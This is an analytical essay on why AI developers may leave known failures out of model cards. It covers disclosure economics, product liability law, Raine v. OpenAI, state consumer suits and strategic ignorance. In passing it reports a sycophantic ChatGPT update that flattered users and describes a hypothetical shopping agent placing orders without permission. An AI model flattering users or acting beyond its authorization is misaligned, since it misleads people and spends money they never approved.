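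A buyer of apples knows to ask about one number, but a language model can fail in thousands of ways, and a customer has to think of a failure before noticing that the card doesn't mention it. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of results. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. If a developer with 100 results publishes its ten best, customers can infer that the other 90 are no better than the tenth, but not whether they are slightly worse or disastrous. A later article, *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008), gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the customer should still wonder what other charts the salesman chose not to show.

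*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player had a piece of information and chose whether to show it to another. Players showed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many recipients were not suspicious enough about what they hadn't seen, unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld information were, on average, right about how the others would respond, which suggests that they withheld it because doing so worked. A company choosing an AI model rarely gets such feedback, because it would have to learn the results that the developer left out.

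A minority of trusting customers is enough to stop unravelling before it is complete. Suppose that every developer has tested its model and publishing is free, but a fifth of customers assume that a silent developer is average, at 50. If sales depend on what customers expect on average, the sixth of developers above a cut-off of 83 can profitably stay silent, whereas none could without the trusting customers.

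Daughety and Reinganum (2006), in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, found a similar effect in a model where customers can also try to infer a product's safety from its price. A small fraction of optimists, who always buy as if the product were very safe, raises profits on both safer and less safe products and weakens the incentive to disclose voluntarily. Unravelling starts when the makers of the safest products publish to set themselves apart, and they have less reason to do so if they already sell well to optimists.

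### Fear of losing sales

When Tang and colleagues asked one developer why a model's documentation contained no detailed limitations, the developer replied that people already understood language models to be unpredictable, then asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". The remark sums up the commercial motive, but the developer worked in academia and independently, on a research model with fewer than 100 downloads a month, so there can't have been many sales to lose. The start-up developer is a better example. That developer admitted to limiting what the company reports on bias and limitations while it concentrated on efficiency figures, which are easier to market.

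How much a developer would lose by publishing its model's limitations depends on what customers assume when it says nothing. In the example with three quarters tested, customers assume a silent developer is at 66.7. A developer actually at 90 would therefore lose about 23 points of their confidence by publishing, while one at 60 would gain almost seven. Fear of lost sales should make developers hide their worst failures and publish the milder ones, at least if customers read sceptically. A model card that lists no limitations, even mild ones, suggests that its developer doesn't expect customers to read it that way.

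Several of the developers interviewed doubted that anyone read their documentation. One had documented ethical questions at length but received no feedback on the section about bias and limitations. Another's team had removed material from its training data at the owners' request and had tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. The team heard that the write-up was good but not necessary. A third said that users skip the documentation and ask about a model on Discord, a chat service.

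The explanation that customers don't read documentation is hard to reconcile with the fear of lost sales, because a weakness that no customer reads about can't drive customers away. A lack of readers is a good reason not to spend a week testing for bias, but a poor reason to leave out a fault the developer already knows about and could write down in a minute.

Customers who ask questions do seem to get answers. The start-up developer said the company tests much more extensively when it builds a model for a particular customer, because it has to prove that the model performs well in the uses that customer considers critical. The conditions for unravelling nearly hold in that case, because the customer knows what to ask about, can insist on evidence and will notice if it doesn't arrive. For its openly released models, the same company runs standard benchmarks and tells users to check performance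 in their own setting.

Some developers documented little because they didn't know how to assess risks, not because they had commercial motives or indifferent readers. In one company, an ethics team tested the model and helped write the section on bias and limitations, the only part of the model card that the developers hadn't written alone. A university group without such a team tested its model informally and could only warn users that models of this kind hallucinate. Others thought a subject was too hard to measure when it wasn't. One developer considered toxicity and bias "way too hard" to document because they vary between cultures, but Tang and colleagues point out that researchers have measured both across cultures.

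Seventeen interviews can show that a motive exists but not how common it is. All the participants were in the United States or the European Union, and only two helped build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. They had also volunteered for a study of documentation, so they probably care about it more than most developers do, and other developers may neglect it more. Tang and colleagues did not look closely at how a team's hierarchy and incentives affect what it publishes, which could matter a great deal in a large laboratory.

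The developers interviewed did raise legal concerns, but mostly about other parts of the documentation. Some kept descriptions of their training data vague because it included copyrighted material. Some were reluctant to describe appropriate uses in case this made them responsible for misuse. Tang and colleagues attribute the missing limitations to marketing, and report no developer who left out a known failure for fear it would be used in court. This is only weak evidence against the legal explanation, because most of these developers adapt models and give them away, and few are obvious targets for a lawsuit.

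## How a written admission of a failure can be used in court

OpenAI is a much more obvious target for a lawsuit than a hobbyist who gives away an adapted model. By the end of November 2026, at least eleven American states and many families had sued it over the safety of its products. If fear of lawsuits leads any company to leave failures out of its documents, it should lead a company in OpenAI's position to do so.

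The argument that liability discourages documentation has four steps:

1. A published failure mode proves that the developer knew about it.
2. Proof of knowledge makes the developer more likely to lose a lawsuit, or makes losing more expensive.
3. A developer that leaves the failure out avoids this.
4. Developers therefore leave failures out.

Leaving a limitation undocumented may not protect a company from liability, because plaintiffs have other ways to find out what it knew, and saying nothing can also be unlawful.

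### How far liability depends on knowledge

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. The American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes that law in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which courts often consult. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without them. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone at the company knew of the danger.

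California's courts use a similar test. A manufacturer must warn of dangers it knew about or could have known about from the scientific knowledge available when it sold the product. This is a form of strict liability, so the manufacturer can't defend itself by showing that it took care. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable company would have given the warning.

The duty to warn covers limitations that a developer knew about and withheld, and probably most of those it didn't test for. The developer has a good defence mainly for limitations found only after release. Proof that it actually knew of a limitation still helps the plaintiff, because a single quotation may be enough, whereas proving that it could have known takes expert witnesses and arguments about testing.

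Section 10 of the Restatement extends the duty to warn beyond the sale, and courts in many states, though not all, recognise some version of it. A seller must warn existing users if it knows or should know of a substantial risk that is serious enough to justify the effort, can identify users who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them with a warning they can act on. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers has an account for nearly every user and can put a message on their screens the same day, whereas a company that sold lawnmowers through shops 15 years ago may have no idea who owns them. People who have downloaded a model are also much harder to reach than users of a hosted one. For a hosted model, a failure that nobody could have predicted at release can therefore become one that the company must disclose soon afterwards.

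A product liability claim requires the chatbot to be a product, which defendants can dispute because this area of law developed around physical goods. Plaintiffs usually add negligence claims, which don't have that requirement.

Knowledge matters more for punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In California the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. A company can't consciously disregard a danger it doesn't know about, so a system card describing the failure would help the plaintiff as evidence that the company knew. The plaintiff must also trace the misconduct to someone senior, such as an officer or managing agent. The system card would help with that too, since senior staff can hardly claim they didn't know what the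 company published about its main product.

For a rich company, punitive damages may be the largest part of the risk. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, but a plaintiff awarded $5 million in compensation could still receive another $45 million in punitive damages.

In a Florida case about a mass shooting by a ChatGPT user, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the user planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A system card might show that the company knew how often its model fails to recognise such plans, though it couldn't show that the company knew one user's plans.

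### The company's own words in Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court after the death of their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT. In the *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed that October, the Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model he used, was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn people of its dangers. They bring each claim in both strict liability and negligence, and they ask for punitive damages.

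These are allegations, and OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California's courts have combined many private suits against the company into one proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that, as of 1 December 2026, families in San Francisco still did not know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

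Courts normally exclude statements made outside court as hearsay, but a plaintiff may use a company's own statements against it. The Raines use several of OpenAI's, including its account of how GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", which they call an admission. OpenAI was describing a sycophantic update that it released on 25 April 2025, two weeks after the last conversation in the case, and withdrew later that month. The Raines argue that OpenAI designed the earlier version to behave in much the same way, and that version may have done so, but the quotation doesn't establish this. A company's lawyers might conclude that a frank account of one version's faults could be used against the company in a case about any other version.

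The complaint also uses the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025, as evidence against the older GPT-4o. The Raines infer from the card that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with isolated prompts, recording one answer to each harmful request. In that kind of test, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions, but it scored 73.5% in conversations of several turns, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT. The Raines argue that OpenAI had "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores" and concealed the danger.

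The numbers support part of that. A score of 73.5% means that more than a quarter of the answers failed, and OpenAI seems to have been able to test longer conversations when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. The weakness would then be an untested limitation, which may be enough for a failure-to-warn claim. Concealment is harder to infer, because a result from 2025 doesn't prove what OpenAI knew in 2024, and the complaint states only that the card "suggests" how the earlier testing worked. If the two tests also used different requests, some of the gap could come from harder questions rather than longer conversations.

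A developer that includes an older model in a new model's card, to show whether the new one is better, may give plaintiffs new evidence about the older model, which millions of people have already used. Lawyers could reasonably suggest leaving the comparison out, but OpenAI has continued to publish such comparisons, including in its GPT-6 Astra card.

On the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI published a blog post with a more direct admission that "these safeguards can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It said it had learned this "over time", which leaves open when it knew. The Raines plead that OpenAI either found the weakness in testing and released GPT-4o anyway, or learned of it in the following months and kept quiet. In the first case, OpenAI would have withheld a known limitation at release. In the second, it might have withheld a limitation found in use, and the duty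 to warn after sale would then matter more.

Later in the same complaint, the Raines call OpenAI's emphasis on long conversations "a distraction" and argue that the real cause was its decision to drop a rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss self-harm. Plaintiffs are entitled to argue both ways, but OpenAI got no credit for its candour. Publishing only favourable results would have given it little protection either, because the Raines also cite OpenAI's claim that its moderation system detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy as evidence that it could have intervened.

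### Why a fix is safer than an explanation

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 gives some protection to admissions made after an injury. If a company takes a step that would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that it would look like a confession. The plaintiff may still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company denies that it was.

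Adding a warning to a model card after an accident would normally count as such a step, but investigating what went wrong wouldn't. Federal appeals courts have generally held that the rule covers the repair but not the tests or reports that led to it, because analysis alone doesn't make anything safer. The First Circuit took this view in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* in 1992, for example.

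This creates an awkward incentive for AI developers, because a company that quietly retrains its model is better protected than one that also explains what it had missed, as OpenAI did after the sycophancy episode. If a system card describes new safeguards and also reports new test results for an old model, the rule would probably cover the safeguards but not the test results.

The Raines sued in a state court in San Francisco, where California's version of the rule applies instead of the federal one. The state's Supreme Court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that California's version doesn't cover strict liability claims, whereas the federal rule has explicitly covered product defects since 1997. OpenAI's later safety measures could therefore be easier to use against it in the state court than in a federal one. In the complaint, however, Edelson PC mostly attacks those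 measures as inadequate, calling the parental controls and other changes "cosmetic" and arguing that the company still hasn't restored the rule that mattered.

Both versions protect only steps taken after the injury in question. Chatbots change every few weeks and have a huge number of users, so any disclosure comes after some people's injuries and before other people's. A disclosure published in August is a later admission in a lawsuit over an injury in April. If someone else is injured in October, the company may want to show the jury the same disclosure as an earlier warning.

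### What silence does and doesn't hide

A failure that isn't in the model card may still be in the company's files. Once a lawsuit begins, each side can demand relevant records from the other through discovery. These could include test results, chat messages and earlier drafts of the card. Confidential legal advice is exempt, but the facts behind it aren't, so a developer can't make a failure rate secret by sending it to a lawyer. A developer is most likely to have nothing to hand over if it never learns of or records the failure, rather than only leaving it out of the card.

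A company's undisclosed knowledge of a defect can count against it in court, as it did in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a California case about a fire in a Ford Pinto. The plaintiffs had evidence that Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness of the fuel tank before the car went on sale, and Ford's failure to disclose it became part of the case against the company. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

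Staying silent about a weakness can still help a developer, because plaintiffs have to write their complaint before discovery starts, and a judge can dismiss it if it doesn't contain enough facts. The Raines had their son's conversations, press reports and OpenAI's publications, but without the GPT-5 system card they could not have quoted the 73.5% figure. Many people who are harmed may also never connect the harm with a known weakness unless they read about it.

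A made-up example shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose a failure that a company has not disclosed injures ten people, who each sue for $2 million. If the company's records stay hidden, each has a 20% chance of winning, and the company can expect to pay $4 million in total. If the records come out, the chance rises to 60% and each winner gets another $4 million in punitive damages, so the expected total is $36 million. If the company had instead published the failure, and some users had heeded the warning, the failure might have injured only eight people. With a 40% chance of winning each case and no punitive damages, the company could expect to pay $6.4 million.

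On these numbers, silence is cheaper only if the records have less than a 7.5% chance of being disclosed. The threshold would be 30% without punitive damages, or 27.5% with punitive damages if half the injured people would never have sued a silent company. A company that expects its records to stay private may therefore be better off financially saying nothing, but that is probably not true of a company already facing discovery in dozens of lawsuits.

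### Safety claims without the failures

States can also sue developers under consumer protection laws, which prohibit deceptive claims about products. An attorney general can often enforce these laws without proving that any particular person relied on the claim. A true statement can also be deceptive if it leaves out facts that would change how people understand it.

Florida sued OpenAI first, in June 2026. According to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while concealing risks, and failed to warn users about several of them. The first numbered paragraph of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) reads only "Not so", with a footnote citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

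On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls and other protections for young users. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 for each violation, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the total would be $1 billion.

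Texas followed with a suit against OpenAI on 23 October and named Altman personally. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026) reports that the petition alleges a failure to warn and accuses OpenAI of promoting a product that "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability". Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026) reports that Texas also wants up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasted the company's assurances that it strictly controlled its experiments with its alleged knowledge that its models "do not behave predictably".

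The states may still lose. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The suits are therefore closer to one argument filed eight times than to eight independent judgments. Texas's attorney general was in a close Senate race when he sued. But a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of defending a suit as well as the chance of losing it, and these suits make silence about known risks look less safe than step 3 assumes.

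The eight states' complaints against OpenAI are a fairly weak argument for better model cards. The reported claims mostly concern marketing, assurances to parents and the app's age rating, so a company could reduce its exposure by making fewer promises, without documenting any more failures. The states also cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving its autonomous agents against the company. A cautious lawyer could conclude from the complaints that a company should disclose more, or that it should say less about everything.

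### When a warning protects the company

An adequate warning is a defence to a failure-to-warn claim. The Raines argue that a reasonable company would have told users, families and regulators that ChatGPT's protections degrade during normal conversations. OpenAI wrote something close to this in the blog post that the Raines treat as an admission. If the company had told parents the same thing a year earlier, the statement would have been evidence for the defence.

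A warning's placement matters as much as its date, because courts consider whether the people at risk would notice and understand it. A sentence on page 140 of a system card would do little to warn a parent who has never heard of system cards, and the Raines want a court to order "clear, prominent warnings" about psychological dependency. The same sentence could be adequate for a business that builds products on the model. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn final users by adequately warning the company it sells to, if it reasonably relies on that company to pass the warning on. Courts may or may not extend this rule to AI models, but downstream developers who read system cards seem like the kind of buyer the rule was meant for.

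If a firm that uses a model to place orders for its staff switches off OpenAI's confirmation policy and then complains about an unauthorized order, OpenAI can point to the failure rates in its card. A general statement that models make mistakes would help OpenAI much less, because the firm couldn't have learned from it what to guard against. In answering the Raines, OpenAI pointed to its terms of use, under which customers should not rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth. That warning is about factual errors, which are quite different from what the Raines complain of.

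A warning also affects the argument over causation. The plaintiff has to show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm, and the Raines allege that one would have let them prevent or monitor their son's use of ChatGPT. Courts in some states presume that people would have followed a missing warning, so a company that gave none has to prove that the plaintiff wouldn't have followed it. A company that did warn can argue that the plaintiff ignored the warning.

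A published warning does not by itself defeat a claim that the design was defective. Under the Restatement, a company can't rely on a warning alone if it could reasonably have designed out a serious danger. A published failure rate may even help the plaintiff, particularly if a competitor's model or the company's next version fails less often. In a case like *Raine*, an earlier warning would have helped OpenAI with the two failure-to-warn claims but could have hurt it on the two design claims. It might not have ruled out punitive damages, because the Raines also object that OpenAI kept the product on the market after learning of the weakness.

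### The case in Catastrophic Liability

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's legal exposure. The argument starts from negligence law, under which American courts give weight to an industry's usual practice but can find it unreasonable. In a 1932 case, a court held that the owner of a tugboat without a working radio receiver had breached its duty of care. Tugs commonly did without one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost.

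According to Kierans and colleagues, voluntary standards have some legal force because a court could use the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, to judge what a reasonable developer would do. A developer could then use its records of how it identified and handled risks to show that it met the standard, which would be hard to do without them.

As in the tugboat case, common practice wouldn't make it reasonable to leave failures out of a model card, especially when the developer already has the result and could publish it in one line. As OpenAI and Anthropic report more failures, a competitor that writes only that its model may hallucinate will find it harder to argue that a more specific warning was impractical.

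Kierans and colleagues cite evidence from older industries that documentation benefits those who produce it. They cite research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, attorneys and insurers and concluded that comprehensive records of good governance can significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. In aviation, certification includes detailed software documentation, which Kierans and colleagues argue has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. They contrast this with Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident, where formal compliance allowed people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge".

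This is reasonable evidence that records can help a careful company, but it doesn't easily apply to a list of failures in a model card. The nuclear research is about governance, meaning who was responsible for a risk and what they did about it. A record that a company found a failure makes it look careful if it also shows that the company fixed the failure, but could support punitive damages if it shows that the company did nothing. The outcomes of actual cases would also be stronger evidence than what professionals say they would give credit for.

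Nuclear power and aviation also differ from AI development. Federal law caps what American nuclear operators can owe for an accident, which limits how much an incriminating record can add to their liability. AI developers have no comparable cap under ordinary negligence law. Aviation regulators require documentation from every manufacturer, so none takes the risk of being the only one to provide it. Insurers and judges can also read a company's records without the public seeing them. *Catastrophic Liability* therefore makes a stronger case for keeping good internal records than for publishing them, although a company with good records has less to fear from publishing.

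### When writing it down helps

| What the developer wrote, and when | Likely effect on its legal position |
|---|---|
| A specific warning, before the injury, where the person at risk would see it | Helps against a failure-to-warn claim |
| A specific failure rate in a system card, before a business customer's loss | Probably helps, if the customer could have acted on it |
| The same failure rate in a system card, before a consumer's injury | Mixed: it proves knowledge but may not count as a warning |
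| A general statement that the model makes mistakes | Little effect either way |
| A description of a failure that the developer could reasonably have fixed | Hurts on defective design, even if it helps on failure to warn |
| An explanation published after the injury | Usually hurts, though later fixes get some protection |
| A failure in internal records but not in the card, alongside public claims of safety | Hurts most, if the records come out |

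There is little direct evidence for step 4 of the liability argument, which is about what developers actually do. The clearest evidence would be a draft card that describes a failure and a published version from which a lawyer had removed it. The Raines have to infer concealment from test scores and the timing of OpenAI's statements, and Tang and colleagues found no example in their interviews. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card is evidence against the step. In August 2026, while families were suing the company over self-harm, OpenAI reported that its new model had done worse than the old one in simulated conversations on that subject. Its lawyers may have wanted this published, because an early warning is useful to the defence. But companies normally keep drafts private, and legal advice about them can stay confidential even in a lawsuit, so lawyers could often be removing failures from cards without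 outsiders seeing an example.

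## Why a developer may prefer not to test or not to write things down

Leaving a failure out of a model card doesn't remove it from the company's files, so a company worried about lawsuits may prefer never to run the test or write down the result. This is called strategic ignorance, which means choosing not to learn or record something because knowing it would put one at a disadvantage.

Suppose a tester sees a shopping agent place two orders without permission. A manager who says that nobody has time to investigate before the launch may be honest. A manager who tells the tester to keep such things out of the chat channel is choosing ignorance, at least in the written record. If the team has measured how often this happens and the manager leaves the result out of the model card, the company is hiding something it knows.

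One way to tell strategic ignorance from a lack of time is to ask whether the developer would want the result if somebody else did the work for free. A team that was only overworked would be glad to have it. Outsiders can rarely check this, and the two motives can also mix, because a team short of time will find it easiest to drop a test whose result nobody wants.

### What a test is worth to the developer

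The earlier example of unravelling treated the share of developers that had tested as fixed, but Polinsky and Shavell let each firm decide whether to pay for a test. At first they assume that firms don't pay for the harm their products do, and they compare mandatory disclosure, under which a firm must publish whatever it learns, with voluntary disclosure, under which it can keep quiet.

Suppose a developer's model costs nothing to produce and harms each customer by either 0 or 0.8, with equal chance. The model's value to customers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and customers buy if its value to them exceeds the price plus the harm they expect. The share who buy is therefore 1 − price − expected harm. The developer earns the most by charging (1 − expected harm)/2, for a profit of (1 − expected harm)²/4.

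| What customers believe about the model | Expected harm | Best price | Share who buy | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is safe | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| It could be either | 0.4 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.09 |
| It is harmful | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 |

Under mandatory disclosure, a developer that tests is equally likely to earn 0.25 or 0.01, an average of 0.13. Without testing it earns 0.09, so testing raises its average earnings by 0.04.

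Under voluntary disclosure, a developer with a bad result can stay silent and look like one that hasn't tested. If few others test, customers still expect a harm of 0.4 from a silent developer, which earns 0.09. A developer that tests then earns 0.17 on average, so the test is worth 0.08. The test is worth more if many developers test, reaching 0.12 if all do, because customers become more suspicious of silence and an untested developer earns less. Developers therefore run tests costing between 0.04 and 0.08 only if they can keep the results to themselves.

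In this range, a duty to disclose can leave customers knowing less. If every developer can test for 0.05, none does so under the duty, and customers learn nothing. Without the duty, all of them test, those with safe models publish, and customers correctly conclude that the others have harmful models. Developers would prefer the duty, because they earn 0.08 on average after paying for the test, compared with 0.09 if nobody tests. Without the duty they keep testing because a developer that stopped on its own would earn only 0.01.

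More testing isn't always worth its cost. In this example, the information is worth 0.06 to customers and developers combined, so society gains 0.01 from the extra testing if a test costs 0.05 and loses 0.01 if it costs 0.07. A duty to disclose works better when it doesn't discourage anyone from testing. If half of developers can test for 0.03 and the rest can't test at any price, the same developers test with or without the duty. The duty then reveals the bad results, and developers who haven't tested are no longer suspected of hiding them. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple rule for when the gain from disclosure outweighs the loss of testing.

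Their model leaves out a major reason to test software, which is to fix it. If the developer in the example could make a harmful AI model safe for 0.05, a test would be worth 0.135 under either rule, because developers would fix harmful models and have no bad results to hide. A duty to disclose should therefore mainly discourage tests for failures that are expensive to fix.

The model also can't explain why a developer would refuse a free test. In the model, a test always has some value, even under mandatory disclosure, so a developer would refuse one only if knowing the result harmed it in some further way. Damages over an older AI model with the same fault could be such a harm, because the developer can't escape them by publishing the result or withdrawing the new AI model. If a bad result added more than 0.08 to those damages, a developer with a duty to disclose would refuse even a free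 test. The Raines used the GPT-5 system card against GPT-4o, which shows how testing a new product can create legal trouble over an old one.

Medical devices offer an indirect check on the theory. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some devices and released 6 million reports of adverse events that it had withheld from the public. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%. They attribute the fall mainly to what firms learned about competitors' products, rather than to losing the ability to withhold information about their own. Innovation isn't the same as safety testing, but the finding is a reason not to assume that losing the right to withhold information discourages companies most.

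### When the developer pays for the harm

Polinsky and Shavell then add liability to the model. Under a negligence rule, firms take enough care in making the product to avoid liability, so customers still bear the harm and the earlier results hold.

This conclusion is less useful for AI than it sounds, because Polinsky and Shavell leave out negligence in failing to disclose a danger, which is a large part of what plaintiffs such as the Raines allege. A developer could take great care in training a model and still lose a case over a missing warning.

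Under strict liability in their model, customers know they will get full compensation, so they have no reason to care about the risk, and a duty to disclose makes no difference. The firm still has a reason to test, because it needs to know its costs. In the example, it would charge 0.5 for a safe model, 0.9 for a harmful one and 0.7 if it didn't know which it had. A test is worth 0.04 to the firm whether or not it has to publish the result. The price of 0.9 keeps most people away from the harmful model, even if they never read its model card.

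Customers can also reduce some harms themselves, for example by putting a spending cap on a shopping agent. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a strictly liable firm would then want to publish even unfavourable information, so that customers take precautions. This works only if courts refuse compensation to careless customers, who would otherwise have little reason to take care.

Actual strict liability is much weaker than this. California's duty to warn covers only dangers that were knowable at the time of sale, many injured people never sue, and a small developer could go bankrupt before paying. In *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, Friehe and Schulte studied a firm that also needs a regulator's approval for its product. They found that the firm may look for too little information if it isn't liable for all the harm, but may also look for too much under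 either full or limited liability. Raising a developer's liability therefore won't necessarily bring its testing closer to the right amount.

### Advice to keep dangers out of writing

Companies can get explicit advice on what not to record. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a 2016 article from FindLaw, a legal information website, on writing corporate documents that minimize the risk of litigation. In the article's example, an engineer notices a possible liability in a design and emails a supervisor. The engineer means to help, but the email may implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises". The paper remarks on the choice of "when" rather than "if".

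They conclude that, without requirements to document dangers, developers in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to suppress such documentation. One website article is good evidence that the advice exists, but not that AI developers follow it. An engineer could also follow the advice and still report the fault by telephone. But a spoken warning is easy to forget, and whoever heard it may have left by the time somebody plans the next version.

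Casper and colleagues also cite the Pinto case, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), as one that a company lost after communicating risks internally in a form the other side could obtain. According to the California Court of Appeal's opinion, a 1972 Pinto stalled on a freeway and burst into flames when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. Ford's tests had shown the fuel tank's weakness at only 20 miles per hour, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*.

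The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation, on top of the punitive damages. Ford might well have owed the compensation even without any crash tests on file, because an expert could have pointed out to the jury that the Pinto had unusually little space between the fuel tank and the rear of the car. The tests mattered most for the punitive award, which required more than a bad design. A company could equally conclude from the case that it shouldn't test or that it should fix what its tests reveal.

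The case's reputation may also discourage record-keeping more than its result should. According to Horvitz & Levy's *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (2010), a law firm's blog post, the newspaper reported the jury's original punitive award as the sum the appeals court ordered Ford to pay. An executive who remembered that figure would think the final punitive damages were about 36 times as large as they were.

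Casper and colleagues argue that required documentation can reverse the incentive. They call this the "7D effect", short for the duty to due diligence from discoverable documentation of dangerous deeds. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. The law requires developers to assess risks and document what they find, so writing nothing becomes a violation in itself.
2. Authorities see the full documents and the public sees a redacted version, so a developer can't satisfy the requirement with empty phrases.
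3. Courts can compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors, so a thin record looks careless.
4. The safest way to have a good record is then to manage the risks well.

The third step was still hypothetical in February 2025, when none of the seven jurisdictions reviewed had given courts an explicit power to make this comparison.

This argument is compatible with Polinsky and Shavell's because the two concern different duties. A company that only has to publish what it knows can choose not to find out. Casper and colleagues would also require developers to carry out the assessment, and Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would not reduce testing if the government could perfectly regulate which tests firms run.

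Governments know too little to specify every test a developer should run. As Polinsky and Shavell point out, American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A law could similarly require a test of how a language model responds to self-harm, but it couldn't list every combination of language, medicine and brand name that might produce a wrong dose. The 7D effect should therefore be strongest for tests that a regulator can name in advance. For other tests, the effect depends on courts noticing that a competitor tested more thoroughly.

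### Why cyber investigators stopped writing reports

Lawyers have visibly affected the records kept of computer break-ins. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, with people who deal with such breaches, including lawyers, technical investigators and insurers. After a breach, the victim often calls a lawyer, who hires investigators to find out what happened, partly to keep their findings out of a later lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege, the exemption for confidential legal advice, can cover these findings, and a related rule protects documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect litigation.

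The protection is unreliable. In 2019, a breach at the bank Capital One exposed the personal data of 100 million customers. The bank's law firm directed the investigation and received the report first, but a federal court still ordered the bank to give the report to the people suing it, because the bank hadn't shown that the report would have looked substantially different without the prospect of litigation.

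Many lawyers responded by not having a report written. Of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed, none always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer recalled getting written reports about 75% of the time before the Capital One ruling in 2020, and less than 25% of the time afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

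Several lawyers said they would be unlikely to want a report if the investigation had found extremely poor security, whereas a company that had suffered a breach despite good security was more likely to get one. Some objected particularly to written recommendations, because if investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes only three, the victim of a later breach can point to the six it did not make.

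Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that without written recommendations, companies couldn't check their progress months later, and IT staff had no document to support a request for a bigger budget. When lawyers passed on the advice themselves, they often got technical details wrong. Many of the lawyers, though, thought spoken recommendations were good enough.

This is the clearest evidence here that people write differently when what courts can demand changes. However, it comes from people's own accounts, and Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is. Courts have not settled the matter since. *Privilege Under Pressure*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that some courts remain sceptical and suggests that companies manage who receives updates on an investigation and how.

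The comparison with AI works best for investigations after something has gone wrong. A developer whose chatbot has harmed someone is in much the same position as Capital One was, with a lawsuit likely and a technical team trying to find the cause. Developers don't always keep quiet, since OpenAI published an account of its sycophancy episode, but outsiders can't count the accounts that other developers decided not to write.

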